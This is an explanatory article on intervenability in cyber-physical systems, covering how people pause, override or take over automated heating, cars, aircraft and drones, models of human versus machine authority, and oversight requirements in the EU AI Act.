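# Intervenability in cyber-physical systems: how people change, stop or take over automated machines

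## What it means to be able to intervene

Intervenability is the property of an automated system that lets people adjust it, stop it or take over its controls while it is running. The idea applies above all to cyber-physical systems, such as automated cars, factory robots, insulin pumps and modern home heating. Geisberger and Broy (2015), in *Living in a networked world*, a research agenda from acatech, Germany's national academy of science and engineering, describe such systems as using sensors to capture what is happening in the physical world and actuators (motors, valves, switches) to act on it. Software links the two, often over a network. Being able to step in matters more here than in ordinary software because actuators can cause physical harm without a person first acting on the software's output, as when an automated car rolls into a tree.

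Home heating shows the mechanism in a simple form. A thermometer in the living room, the sensor, measures 20 °C. A small computer, the controller, holds a target value of 21 °C, subtracts the measurement and gets a difference of one degree. It then turns the difference into a command, for instance by a rule that opens the radiator valve by 50 per cent for every missing degree. A motor on the valve, the actuator, carries out the command. Hot water flows, the room warms, and the thermometer takes a new reading. With T for the target, M for the measurement and K for the factor of 50 per cent per degree, the valve opening u is

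u = K × (T − M)

within the limits of 0 and 100 per cent. At 19 °C the valve stands fully open, at 20.5 °C a quarter open, and at 21 °C it is shut. Engineers call this circle a control loop, and it can run all winter without anyone touching it.

A person can intervene in the heating control loop at several points. She can change the target temperature, turn the valve by hand, hold a warm lamp next to the thermometer, or cut the power. Each action changes what the heating would otherwise have done, but some effects last longer than others. A new target may stay in place permanently, while the motor may reverse her change to the valve at the next temperature reading. If she cuts the power, the house keeps cooling until someone turns it back on.

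### From data protection to machines

The word "intervenability" came to engineering from German data protection. Martin Rost, who worked for the data protection authority of the state of Schleswig-Holstein, gave a talk in Bonn called *Die Neuen Schutzziele* ("the new protection goals") (Rost, 2010). He listed *Intervenierbarkeit* beside transparency and unlinkability (keeping data from separate contexts apart). A few months later, Rost and Bock (2011), in *Privacy by Design and the New Protection Goals*, proposed six goals by adding these three to the three established goals of IT security, which are confidentiality, integrity and availability. They wanted to make data protection practical by setting goals that an organisation could pursue with the same kinds of risk analysis and protective measures it already used for security.

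In that setting, intervening meant acting on records. According to the summary in *From Interaction to Intervention*, a 2018 workshop paper by Herrmann, Schmidt and Degeling, Rost and Bock wanted people to be able to withdraw consent, object to the result of an automated decision or ask for their data to be deleted. They suggested that each organisation might set up a single point of contact for such requests. Such a right is of little use if the organisation cannot carry it out, so *SDM Methodology V1.0*, a handbook of the German data protection authorities, also requires that whoever is responsible for the data can intervene at every stage, from collection to erasure.

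Hansen, Jensen and Rost (2015), in *Protection Goals for Privacy Engineering*, defined intervenability as the property that "intervention is possible concerning all ongoing or planned privacy-relevant ..." The techniques they list, which include help desks, configuration menus, a stop button for processes and manual override of automated decisions, could also apply to machines. They place intervenability and integrity at opposite ends of one axis. Full integrity means that nobody alters the data or the process and the organisation running it decides how it works, while full intervenability means that every kind of change is possible and the individual decides. No system can have both in full, and the same conflict arises with equipment that several people share. For example, the people in a house cannot rely on the heating if any of them can change it at will.

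Geisberger and Broy brought the term to cyber-physical systems. Their definition, which appears in a chapter on privacy, still starts with data. People should be able to determine how far a system observes them and what it does with the results. They should also be able to intervene "on their own initiative as and when they deem it necessary", which can include switching off, at least temporarily, the functions that affect them personally. In the same passage, Geisberger and Broy say that the companies that run such systems should be able to influence and interrupt every process and every component.

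A second line of thought began in software design, with no connection to privacy. In 1992 Thomas Herrmann, a German researcher on work and information technology, wrote about "intervening use". As Herrmann and colleagues recount, he was thinking of people using ordinary interactive programs who reach an expected goal by steps the designers had not planned, or who pursue a goal of their own. No autonomous machine was involved, and users were departing from the designers' sequence of dialogue steps. Herrmann and colleagues still find the idea's link to exploration useful. Users can try things out only if they can immediately see the effect of a change and undo it.

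### Intervention and granularity of control

*Intervention User Interfaces* (Schmidt and Herrmann, 2017) names both lines of work as related concepts, then defines its own concept, intervention, as an action that a user takes while an automated system is in use and that "initiates a diversion from the predefined behavior." The action must come during use, so choosing the settings before the system starts does not count. It must also divert behaviour that would have gone on without it, so steering an ordinary car is not an intervention, because without the driver there is no steering to divert.

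Their other central term is granularity of control, the number of actions a person needs to get the desired effect from a system. They use parking as an example. In a conventional car, the driver assesses the situation and corrects steering, accelerator or brake every 100 to 500 milliseconds, so a thirty-second manoeuvre would take 60 to 300 corrections. A parking assistant reduces this to two steps, picking the space and starting the procedure. With an autonomous car, the driver gets out and walks away. Control is coarser in each case than in the one before. During an intervention, the person temporarily returns to finer control over some part of the task, and afterwards the automation carries on.

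Schmidt and Herrmann give two reasons not to keep people in fine control throughout. First, people are bad at watching a system that works well for hours and then reacting in a crisis, and airline pilots are their warning example. Second, users have no reason to stay involved as long as the system does what they expect. Schmidt and Herrmann add that no developer can foresee every exception, and that if users can step in when one occurs, the developer has to prepare for fewer of them and can automate more.

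That last argument is somewhat doubtful, because it leaves the user rather than the developer to handle unforeseen cases, and by the first argument the user is probably not paying attention. A year later, Herrmann and colleagues acknowledge that the user may not recognise in time that an intervention is necessary, and they call this a challenge for the whole concept. They seek to address it through deliberate design, with alarms that come early enough and draw the user's attention.

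Intervention complicates the design of even very simple devices. Schmidt and Herrmann give the example of a lamp with a motion sensor and a daylight sensor. The installer configures the lamp by setting its thresholds and timing, while someone who keeps the light on longer this evening, or turns it off right now, is intervening. The designer has to decide what happens when the switch conflicts with a sensor, how long the switch overrides it, and how people in the room can tell.

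### Six levels of intervention

*Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (Herrmann, 2026, preprint of a book chapter) sorts interventions into six levels by the mental effort they require. All six are possible in a house with the heating set to 21 °C.

1. The person pauses the automation. The resident burns the dinner, opens the windows and suspends the heating for fifteen minutes. She has one thing to plan, which is when the heating should resume. In Herrmann's own example a driver halts an automatic parking manoeuvre until a group of children has passed.

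2. The person takes over in detail. While she bleeds air from the radiators, the resident works the valve herself for an hour, a little more open, a little less, with an eye on the thermometer. On the road this is the driver who steers through a construction site and then lets the car drive again. Routine carries much of the work.

3. The person changes data, thresholds or rules, and the loop keeps running with the new values. Twelve guests are coming and will warm the room, so the resident sets the target to 18 °C until midnight. She has to anticipate the effect: at a room temperature of 20 °C the valve used to stand half open, and now it is shut. The "party mode" of many heating controls, which Herrmann cites as an existing example of intervening, usually works in the opposite direction and keeps the daytime temperature past the hour at which the programme would lower it.

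4. The person makes such a change in order to find something out. The resident lowers the target by one degree for an evening to see whether anyone in the family notices. Herrmann's example also comes from heating. Somebody raises the threshold of a predictive alarm to learn whether the alarm rightly stays silent although the water level fluctuates. The action is no harder than at the third level, but now she must observe the result and adjust her plan to it.

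5. The person makes a change for a future period. On Friday the resident sets 16 °C for the coming week, when the family will be away. There is no quick feedback to correct her. If she enters the wrong return date, she learns of it in a cold hallway.

6. The person influences several processes that affect one another. The heat pump, the car charger and the washing machine all draw on the solar panels, and the resident delays all three until the sun is back. Meanwhile the house cools and the car stays empty, and when the sun does return all three will want power at the same moment.

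Herrmann repeats the same six levels in a second row for decisions on single cases, such as somebody holding back a warehouse order until a storm has passed. Predictive maintenance falls between the two rows because the system monitors a pump continuously, while the plant operator handles each warning as a separate case.

Herrmann derived the levels by analysis, not by experiment. He based them on action regulation theory, which comes from work psychology and divides an action into developing a goal, orienting, planning, monitoring and processing feedback. The order of the levels follows from his assumption that the amount of planning determines the effort.

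The heating example casts some doubt on the order of the levels. Most people would find it easier to turn a dial from 21 to 18 (level 3) than to work a valve by hand for an hour (level 2). Herrmann could rightly answer that working the valve involves little planning, but it takes constant attention, which hardly counts in the scale. His examples also overlap. The short command "slow down" belongs to level 2 and reducing speed for a drive through a scenic landscape belongs to level 3, yet a passenger might well say "slow down" to get that reduction. The six levels are more convincing as a checklist of what an interface could offer than as a scale of difficulty.

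A proper test would be hard to arrange. Herrmann knows of no interface that offers the whole range, only single features such as the party button. Laboratory studies are also difficult because interventions respond to exceptional problems, which researchers cannot anticipate and therefore cannot reproduce at will.

### Intervention, shutdown, workaround and reconfiguration

Herrmann requires interventions at all six levels to be temporary. The automation stays active in the background and takes the task back after a certain time or event. His reason comes from emergency braking assistants in trucks, which may brake unnecessarily when a car joins the motorway close in front. Some drivers therefore switch the assistant off, and now and then they forget to switch it on again. Schmidt and Herrmann write that such drivers regularly cause accidents, though they give no figures. With a button that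 suspended the assistant for a preset time and then signalled its return, drivers would not have to remember to switch it back on.

On this strict reading, an emergency stop is not an intervention, because it ends the process and somebody has to restart it. Privacy engineers use the term more broadly. Hansen and colleagues count the stop button among their techniques, and Hansen (2015), in *The Art of Intervenability for Privacy Engineering*, even includes permanent deactivation. The broader usage is better for machines that can injure people. If a worker's sleeve catches in a roller and she stops the roller, she has intervened successfully, however difficult the restart is. "Intervention" will therefore mean any action by which a person diverts a running automated system from what it would otherwise do, including shutting it down. The restart still matters because, as Herrmann points out,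 people avoid using a stop button that causes serious disruption and let a doubtful process continue.

People can also work around a system. Herrmann and colleagues use the information-systems researcher Steven Alter's definition of a workaround, in which people intentionally do something although routines, instructions, software specifications or regulations imply that they should not. Some workarounds look sensible to nearly everyone, and others are illegal. Suppose a resident has no access to the heating controls and hangs a cold wet cloth over the thermometer. The sensor reads 15 °C although the room is already at its target of 21 °C, so the controller keeps the valve fully open until somebody takes the cloth away. The resident gets more heat by giving the controller a false measurement. An intervention would instead use a means of control that the designers provided, even if they could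 not know what she would use it for.

The boundary is not always clear. In one of Herrmann's examples, a driver sees that her self-parking car is about to roll onto the unprotected soil around a tree, so she stands in front of the tree to make the car change direction sooner. Herrmann treats this as an intervention through the sensors. He notes that it would help if the car recognised the intervention and remembered the obstacle, so that she didn't have to keep standing there. Without that recognition, the car registers only an obstacle, and her action is hard to distinguish from the wet cloth.

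Reconfiguration lasts longer than a temporary intervention. Herrmann gives the example of an office coffee machine with a knob for extra water. Turning the knob is an intervention if it changes one cup, but a reconfiguration if it changes every cup from then on, including those of colleagues who don't expect it. Likewise, a thermostat can be set to 18 °C until midnight or to 18 °C with no end date, and at nine in the evening no one could tell which from the room temperature. A person who steers a different way to work may also want a detour for one day or a permanent change of route. Because the two can look the same, Schmidt and Herrmann insist that the system must make clear which one a person has chosen.

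Reconfiguration also involves other people more than intervention does. Herrmann and colleagues write that in organisations, a lasting change may need the agreement of the users it could affect, or the approval of someone in an authorised role. Frequent interventions of the same kind can be a reason to propose a lasting change, since the preset amount of water, for example, is probably wrong if nearly everybody adds more.

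### Who intervenes, and who takes the initiative

Schmidt and Herrmann define intervention as something "the user" does. Data protection had started from the person whose data the system processes, who may never have used the system. A similar distinction applies to machines. Operators have the assigned task of running or supervising the system, while affected persons are anyone the system acts on, such as passengers, patients, residents or bystanders. One person can be both, as when a homeowner sets her own thermostat. A tenant whose landlord controls the heating from an office is only affected.

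Hansen described homes for people who need support that contain cameras and sensors, even in the bed, so that a monitoring service can react when a resident falls and does not get up. For liability reasons, the installation did not allow anyone to deactivate these devices. Hansen asked what this meant for the privacy of residents, guests and carers, and observed that a temporary off switch would shift the liability. The service can act on the sensor data, but a guest who objects to the monitoring can only leave. A system may therefore be intervenable for its operators but not for the people it monitors.

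The other distinction is whether the person or the system starts the interaction. Geisberger and Broy illustrate their agenda with a driver, Frau Müller, in a highly automated car. At one point the system asks whether she wants to move to a paid premium lane, and she nods. They also require that when she changes cars, the new one interprets her raised hand as a command to stop. Only the raised hand is an intervention on her own initiative, because she chooses the moment, the topic and the possible answers, all of which the system chose when it asked about the lane.

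Alarms lie somewhere in between, because the machine triggers the alarm and the person still decides how to respond. Engineers call the transfer of control from the automation to a person a takeover, and either the system or the person can initiate it. A system can request help only with problems it detects. If the living-room thermometer is next to a lamp, it may read 21 °C while the far end of the room is at 17 °C. The controller then computes a difference of zero, keeps the valve shut and issues no request for help, so someone in the room has to notice the cold.

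## When intervention should be possible and who has the last word

The resident at the cold end of the living room opens the radiator valve by hand, but the thermometer beside the lamp still reads 21 °C, so the motor shuts the valve again at the next reading. The valve cannot follow both commands, so the designer has to decide beforehand which one prevails. Whoever's command prevails has authority over the system, and a human command that takes precedence over the automation's is called an override. Few people would deny the resident authority over her own radiator, but it is much harder to defend giving a driver the same authority when she is about to steer into a car she has not seen.

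### Responsibility and unforeseen situations

Final human authority is the central principle of human-centred automation, a school of design rooted in aviation. Jalaeian, Morey and Rayo (2025), in *Joint Activity Design Heuristics for Enhancing Human-Machine Collaboration*, turn it into a rule they call "Defer to People". They argue that users must be able to take full control of a system because they are responsible for what it does, even while the automation is in control. The rule is one of fourteen that they drew from about 120 articles and revised after 21 practitioners had tried them out. They call for tests of how well the rules work in practice, so this one is supported by reasoning but not yet by experiment.

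Responsibility can also be a reason not to give the operator the last word. Inagaki and Sheridan (2012), in *Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems*, point out that some accidents leave no time to decide and act. It makes little sense to blame an operator for such an accident merely because she held all the authority. Giving her the last word in these cases does not improve safety and only determines who is blamed.

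The other argument for human authority is that design has limits. Schmidt and Herrmann argued that no developer can foresee every exception, and Jalaeian and colleagues add that automation cannot reliably detect when it has misread its surroundings. In their example, mud covers a car's sensors and the computer registers obstacles, but the person in the car can see that the road is clear.

Their gravest example is the Boeing 737 MAX. An automatic system, acting on false readings from a single sensor, repeatedly pushed the nose down while the pilots kept trying to regain control. Two aircraft crashed and 346 people died. The pilots formally had the last word, because they had switches that cut power to the motor involved. But before using them, they had to work out which system was pushing the nose down, within minutes and amid a string of other warnings.

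### Too little time, mistakes and malice

William Rouse, an American systems engineer, objected to the principle in 1988, and Inagaki (2003) discusses his objection in *Adaptive Automation*. If only humans may turn on an automatic aid, it may stay off when they need it most, because they then have no attention to spare for instructing it. A person with enough attention to instruct the aid could probably do the task without it.

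Experiments on whether people or the computer should switch on automation have had mixed results. Among the experiments that Inagaki reviews, Harris and colleagues found that when the workload changed abruptly, letting people switch on the automation could bring less benefit than letting the computer do it. They also found that tired people were less likely to switch it on when they should have. Hancock and colleagues, however, found that people managed one of their tasks more efficiently when they themselves decided whether to automate another.

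People also make mistakes when they do react in time. Near Cali, Colombia, in 1995, the crew of a Boeing 757 responded immediately to a ground-proximity alarm by applying full thrust. But they had forgotten to retract the speed brakes they had extended for the descent, and the aircraft hit a mountain. Inagaki argues that a mechanism to retract the brakes automatically could have prevented the crash. A pilot is unlikely to want full thrust and speed brakes together, so the mechanism would have served the crew's latest intention.

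An absolute right to override would also extend to people who mean harm. In March 2015, the co-pilot of a Germanwings Airbus locked the captain out of the cockpit and set the autopilot to descend into the French Alps, killing all 150 people on board. The passengers bore the consequences of his actions but had no control over the aircraft. To a lesser degree, a driver who pulls out without looking also endangers people in the next lane, who have no control over the driver's car.

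If a designer leaves authority undecided, the person and the machine can end up working against each other. At Nagoya in 1994, the pilot of an Airbus A300-600R unintentionally selected the go-around mode, in which the autopilot climbs away from the runway. He knew about the mode and still wanted to land, but he pushed the nose down instead of following the proper procedure to cancel it. According to Inagaki, the autopilot treated his force as a disturbance and compensated with a stronger command to climb. The pilot then pushed harder, and the aircraft crashed.

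### Approval and veto

There are intermediate arrangements between full human authority and none. Inagaki uses Thomas Sheridan's ten-level scale, which runs from a computer that offers no help (level 1) to one that decides everything and ignores the human (level 10). At level 5, the computer carries out its suggestion if the person approves. At level 6, it goes ahead unless the person vetoes the suggestion within a set time. According to Inagaki, the human has final authority up to level 5 but not from level 6 onward. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, also find a difference in kind between approval and veto. They compare approval to a gate, because nothing happens without it, and a veto to a switch, because it can redirect a process that otherwise runs by itself.

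Whether a machine needs a person's approval or only gives them a veto matters when nobody responds. Suppose a heating controller displays a plan to cool the house to 16 °C and the resident is asleep. The house stays warm if the plan needs her approval, but cools down if she only has a veto.

Some combat aircraft have a system that warns the pilot to "pull up" when the aircraft is about to fly into the ground. If the pilot pulls up hard, the computer does nothing more. If the pilot does not respond, it takes control and flies the aircraft clear. Inagaki places this at level 6, where the computer acts unless the human vetoes it, so it violates the principle of human-centred automation. But it can save a pilot who has blacked out in a tight turn and cannot respond.

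### Needed, allowable and inappropriate actions

A machine that may act or refuse on its own will sometimes be wrong, and its errors have to be weighed against the person's. Inagaki and Sheridan do this for driving by sorting a driver's actions into those the situation requires, those it allows and those that are inappropriate, and then by whether the computer detects them. Two of the six combinations give the machine a reason to step in. In one, the driver omits a required action, as when the car ahead brakes sharply while she is looking elsewhere. In the other, she begins an inappropriate one, as when she steers towards the next lane while a faster car approaches from behind. The machine has no such reason to override actions that are allowable and simply reflect a person's preference, such as changing lanes on an empty road or setting a living room to 23 °C.

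When braking is missing, the computer works in two steps. It classifies the road as safe or unsafe and, if unsafe, checks whether the driver is braking. If she is not, it either sounds a warning or applies the brakes itself. Let d be the probability that it recognises an unsafe road, n the probability that it recognises a driver who is not braking, and r the probability that she reacts properly to a warning. If the two recognition steps fail independently of each other, the chances of avoiding the accident are

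with automatic braking: d × n

with a warning: d × n × r

Since r cannot exceed 1, automatic braking avoids at least as many of these accidents as a warning does. With invented values of 0.95 for d, 0.99 for n and 0.7 for r, automatic braking avoids 94 per cent of them and a warning avoids 66 per cent.

Errors on a safe road, however, favour a warning over an emergency stop. If f is the probability that the computer classifies a safe road as unsafe, a driver who is rightly not braking gets a false warning or a false emergency stop with the same probability, f × n. But a false warning is a nuisance that undermines her trust, while a false stop may cause the car behind to hit her.

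All these probabilities are conditional on the state of the road, and Inagaki and Sheridan do not multiply them by how often each state occurs. Doing so could change the conclusion. Suppose f is 0.01 and there are 10,000 safe moments for every unsafe one in which the driver fails to brake. Automatic braking would then cause about a hundred needless emergency stops for each accident it avoided. For the ratio to be one to one, f would have to fall to about 0.0001. The case for machine authority therefore depends heavily on the rate of false alarms.

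For the lane change, the computer works in the opposite order. It first infers that the driver is about to change lanes, for instance because she glances at the side mirror more often, and then checks whether the lane is free. If it is not, three responses are possible. The computer can warn her. It can apply soft protection, which makes the steering wheel stiffer but lets her push through. Or it can apply hard protection, which ignores her steering for a while. If the computer recognises her intention with probability a, and she gives up the manoeuvre with probability b after a warning or on feeling the stiffer wheel, the chances of avoiding the accident are

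with hard protection: a × d

with soft protection or a warning: a × d × b

Here b may differ between the stiff wheel and the warning. If a is 0.9 and d is 0.95, hard protection avoids 86 per cent of the accidents. With the same values, soft protection avoids 68 per cent if four in five drivers yield to the stiff wheel.

When the lane is free, each of the three responses occurs wrongly with probability a × f. Hard protection then prevents a safe lane change, soft protection makes it take some extra effort, and a warning causes some annoyance. Inagaki and Sheridan doubt that engineers can make f very small, because no single threshold for "unsafe" suits drivers of different skill and caution. A driver's intentions are also harder to detect than a foot on the brake. The computer could wait for better evidence, but a later warning leaves the driver less time to react, so waiting harms warnings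 more than it harms automatic action.

In earlier simulator experiments, Inagaki and two colleagues compared warnings with automatic action, using a computer that made no errors. Warnings did not prevent enough accidents when drivers disregarded them. Drivers readily accepted automatic braking but did not fully accept the hard block on lane changes, although it was the safest option. Inagaki and Sheridan conjecture that people accept a machine that does what they failed to do, but resist one that stops them from doing what they want. They propose soft protection to address this resistance, and suggest that a driver should perhaps also be able to take authority back when automatic braking is wrong.

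### Aborting a takeoff

Authority can also shift within seconds. Inagaki analysed what should happen when an engine fails while an airliner is accelerating along the runway. Under the standard rule, the pilot aborts the takeoff if the aircraft is below V1, the takeoff decision speed, and otherwise continues, climbs and then makes an emergency landing. V1 varies with weight, runway length and other conditions.

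The rule is simple, but the pilot has only one or two seconds to notice the alert, analyse the situation, decide and pull back the throttles. At 140 knots, a plausible V1 for an airliner, the aircraft covers about 72 metres each second. When Inagaki published the analysis in 2000, overruns after wrongly aborted takeoffs were happening every year.

Inagaki's model allows for false alerts and for a pilot who misreads the situation or hesitates to call the alert true or false. A pilot might misread it because a burst tyre or a bird strike can resemble an engine failure. The harm from a wrong or late decision depends on the circumstances. Inagaki compares the expected loss, given that the alert has sounded, under different allocations of authority. Far below V1, the pilot should decide. Very close to V1, the computer should decide if the pilot might hesitate. In between, the better choice depends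 on the situation. This is plausible even without the mathematics, because a pilot who hesitates at low speed still has runway left to reconsider, while hesitating near V1 uses up the runway needed to stop.

Inagaki also showed that leaving the pilot in authority throughout would require a cockpit display that shows "Go" or "Abort". With the usual message, "Engine failure", the pilot has to work out under pressure whether to stop (before V1) or continue (after it). In experiments with Takae and Moray, however, decisions were less accurate with the better display alone than when authority passed between pilot and computer. Passing authority in this way is a form of traded control, in which person and machine control the same task in turn.

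### When an override pays

Banik and Hovakimyan (2026), in *Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams*, ask from the human side when taking control away from the automation is worth the trouble. Their model adds up costs such as tracking error and energy. Let C(A) be the expected future cost if the automation keeps control and C(H) the expected future cost under human control. An attempt to override costs h, which stands for attention and the risk of the transition, and it takes effect with probability p. If it has no effect, the automation carries on and the person has still paid h. Her two options therefore cost

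leave the automation in control: C(A)

attempt an override: h + p × C(H) + (1 − p) × C(A)

The attempt pays if its cost is no higher than the cost of leaving things alone. Subtracting C(A) from both sides and rearranging gives

C(A) − C(H) ≥ h / p

To justify an override, the expected saving from human control must be at least the switching cost divided by the probability that the override takes effect. With a switching cost of 2, the saving must be at least 2.5 if the probability is 0.8, and at least 5 if it is 0.4. A saving of 4 would therefore justify an override only in the first case.

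Banik and Hovakimyan call p the "override propensity" and say that trust, mental load and the importance of the task influence it. In their equations, however, p functions as the probability that an override attempt succeeds, so a reluctant operator and a sticky button would affect it in the same way. Designers can lower the threshold by making the override more reliable or the switch less demanding.

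The automation can also agree to hand over, which makes the change certain but adds an overhead, a. An agreed handover is better than a one-sided override once the saving exceeds a / (1 − p). A one-sided override can therefore be the best choice only if p is at least h / (h + a).

Banik and Hovakimyan tested the method on a simulated quadrotor, a small drone with four rotors, that had to descend to a target altitude within 30 steps of 0.1 seconds each. A second control program stood in for the human and corrected errors faster than the automation did. The switching costs were 0.3 for the human and 0.2 for the automation, so a one-sided override needed a p of at least 0.6. They set p to 0.3 at the start, 0.7 in the middle and 0.4 near the end. The average results over 1,000 runs were as follows.

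| Strategy | Total cost | Switches | Time under human control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switching by the optimal rule | 40.5 | 1.8 | 56% |
| Always human | 43.2 | 0 | 100% |
| Always automation | 45.6 | 0 | 0% |
| Human control whenever the error exceeds a fixed limit | 55.3 | 0.92 | 41% |

By these totals, the rule's cost was 6 per cent lower than that of constant human control and 11 per cent lower than that of constant automation. The paper's conclusion gives 35 and 47 per cent, which does not fit these totals. In the last row, calling in the human whenever the error grew large had a higher cost than never switching. Banik and Hovakimyan attribute this to ignoring the switching costs and the chance that an override fails.

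No person took part in the simulation, and Banik and Hovakimyan did not calibrate p on real operators. The descent lasts three seconds, hardly longer than a pilot has to decide about a takeoff. They also assume that the human and the automation have the same goal, so the model does not cover malice or honest disagreement about what the drone should do.

### How designers have divided authority

Airbus and Boeing chose different kinds of flight-envelope protection, which keeps an aircraft within the speeds and attitudes it can safely fly. On Airbus's fly-by-wire airliners, where computers translate the pilot's commands into movements of the control surfaces, the protection is hard. As long as sensors and computers work normally, a pilot who pulls the sidestick all the way back cannot stall the aircraft, and the computers cap the bank angle at 67 degrees. Boeing gave its 777 soft protection.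 Beyond a bank angle of about 35 degrees, the control wheel becomes harder to turn, but a pilot who applies more force can bank more steeply.

Each choice suits a different emergency. An Airbus pilot who suddenly sees a mountain ahead can pull back as hard as possible without worrying about a stall, while a Boeing pilot can still exceed a limit for a reason the designers never considered. Hard protection also carries the risk that f represented in the driving example. In October 2008, false sensor data led the flight computers of a Qantas Airbus A330 to pitch the nose down twice during normal cruise, injuring more than a hundred people. At first, the captain's pull on the sidestick seemed to have no effect.

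Pilots keep the final authority when an on-board system warns of a collision with another aircraft. The system calls out an instruction such as "climb, climb, climb", and the pilots should begin the manoeuvre within five seconds. According to Inagaki, they may disregard the instruction if they are certain that it is wrong, since the system occasionally gives unnecessary instructions.

Baum and Laux observe that automatic emergency braking in cars happens too fast for anyone to correct in the moment. A driver may still be able to influence it beforehand by adjusting the sensitivity or the trigger distance, perhaps within a range that the law prescribes. They call this anticipatory human involvement. Some truck drivers switch the system off altogether, which removes the protection along with the false alarms.

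*Eliciting operational requirements for transparent adaptive automation strategies in air traffic control* (Veyrié, Kebir and colleagues, 2026) describes a digital assistant with three modes for air traffic controllers. In the first mode, it only monitors and informs. In the second, it recommends an action and waits for confirmation. In the third, it starts the action and notifies the controller, who can veto it. In every mode, the assistant may take on only non-critical tasks, and the controller remains responsible for keeping aircraft apart and resolving conflicts between their paths. Veyrié and colleagues worked out these limits in workshops with experienced controllers, but did not measure whether the design makes air traffic safer.

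Drivers' stated wishes depend a good deal on how they are asked. For *Designing a Guardian Angel*, Maurer, Erbach and colleagues (2018) put 24 people in a driving simulator in which the car could override them without warning. On one route, a police car sped across a junction just as the participant set off, and the automation braked and steered to avoid it. On the other route there was no danger, but the participants were busy with their phones, as instructed, and missed a turn, so the automation braked hard and took the turn for them.

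Afterwards, 23 of the 24 participants wanted the safety function in their own car, while opinions on the navigation function were divided. Their behaviour fits Inagaki and Sheridan's conjecture. During the safety override, most participants reacted little and kept pressing the accelerator, whereas during the unrequested turn, people steered against the car or used the pedals. One man who thought he had the junction under control told the car it was lying.

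The results differed when the participants answered general questions in a questionnaire. Only 8 of the 24 were willing to hand over control in critical situations, 10 said it would depend and 6 wanted to drive without automation. Fourteen said they would stop using such a system if it behaved erratically, which it had never done in the simulator, and only two said they would keep using it. The participants came from Bosch, a car-parts supplier, and Pforzheim University of Applied Sciences, and all but one described themselves as keen on technology, so other drivers may well be more sceptical. Nearly all the participants wanted a warning before the car took over, but an emergency of this kind leaves no time for one.

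### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

European law requires human oversight of some automated systems, but it does not give people the last word in every case. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design systems that the Act classifies as high-risk so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, interpret its output correctly and resist the tendency to rely on it too much. They must also be able to disregard or override its output, and to interrupt the system with a stop button or a similar procedure that halts it in a safe state. The Article requires these abilities only as far as they are appropriate and proportionate, which allows for functions that are too fast for anyone to veto.

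Baum and Laux argue that what counts as oversight depends mostly on the word "effectively". A clerk who has to click "approve" on every decision and never reads any of them is a necessary part of the process, but she does not oversee it. On their reading, an overseer is someone whom the organisation has systematically prepared and who can monitor the system, intervene and thereby reduce the risks substantially. They concede that it is difficult to say how much reduction is enough, because there is no agreed measure of "safe enough".

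As of December 2026, Article 14 does not yet apply. An amending regulation, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed it to leave time for technical standards, as Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now* (2026) explains. It will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, and from 2 August 2028 to systems embedded in regulated products. According to SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* (2026), systems already on the market before the relevant date generally have to comply only if their design changes significantly afterwards.

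Even these dates do not apply directly to many cyber-physical systems. The amended Act, reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), exempts products under one list of sector laws from most of its provisions, including Article 14. That list covers cars and aircraft, and the amendment added machinery. According to the preamble, these sector laws will include corresponding requirements "in due course". SRD Rechtsanwälte report that the European Commission must transfer the requirements to the machinery rules in time for them to apply from 2 August 2028. Medical devices remain under the AI Act, although the Commission may limit individual requirements where medical device law already protects people at least as well.

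### Time, reversibility, knowledge and harm

Whether a person should have the last word depends first on how much time there is. People need several seconds to take over an automated car properly, so a right to override it one second before a collision is useless to the driver. She has to influence the car earlier, through its settings, or afterwards, through the right to take control back.

Who should have the last word also depends on which mistakes people can undo. If the heating wrongly drops to 16 °C, the resident is chilly for an hour, so the controller may as well act first and let her correct it. If her own override is just as easy to reverse, there is no reason to refuse it. An aborted takeoff beyond V1 can't be undone, whoever orders it. It also matters whether the system has a safe state, in which it can remain without causing harm. A command to stop a robot arm should usually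 prevail, even if the person giving it has misjudged the danger, but an aircraft in flight has no comparable way to stop.

A person and a machine often have different information. Radar works in fog, but a driver understands why a police officer is waving her into the oncoming lane. If the designer cannot tell in advance which will have better information, soft protection is a reasonable compromise, because it stops a careless movement but allows a deliberate one.

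A person has a strong claim to the last word, including the right to be wrong, if only they would be harmed. The claim weakens if their mistake would also harm other people.

These considerations can conflict for the same device. A patient with an automated insulin pump bears the harm herself and knows when she is about to go for a run, and her blood sugar changes slowly enough for her to respond. These are reasons to let her reduce or pause the dose whenever she likes. But nobody can remove insulin once it is in the body, and an overdose may leave her unconscious and unable to intervene. A fixed upper limit on each dose is therefore defensible even when she requests more, provided that she and her doctor can change the limit when there is no urgency.

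## What people must be able to see before they intervene

To intervene well, people must notice that something is wrong, find the cause, know what they can do about it and foresee the effects of their action. A patient who is allowed to pause her insulin pump won't do so if she doesn't notice that it is giving her too much insulin. The pilots of the 737 MAX noticed at once that the nose was dropping, but they still had to find out which system was pushing it down. A system's transparency is how well people can tell what it is doing, why, what it will do next and what they can change.

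People can fail at any of these steps. The resident at the cold end of the living room feels the cold without a display, but if she doesn't know that a lamp is warming the thermometer, she may raise the target from 21 to 25 °C. The room warms up, and when somebody switches off the lamp, the controller heats all of it to 25 °C. If the display had shown her that the thermometer read 21 °C, she might have looked for the thermometer and moved the lamp. Even noticing a problem is difficult when people only watch a machine, because hours of uneventful monitoring dull their attention before they must respond quickly to a hazard, as *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring* (2026) describes for automated vehicles.

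### Why the parking car rolls towards the tree

Herrmann thinks a driver should understand automated parking even if she can take the wheel. When the car is about to roll onto the unprotected soil around a tree, it looks the same from the pavement whatever the cause. He wants her to know whether a camera under the car is dirty, the car has no sensor for such ground, or the software is misinterpreting good data. He also separates sensing from deciding, so the car may have registered the soil correctly and still chosen a bad path.

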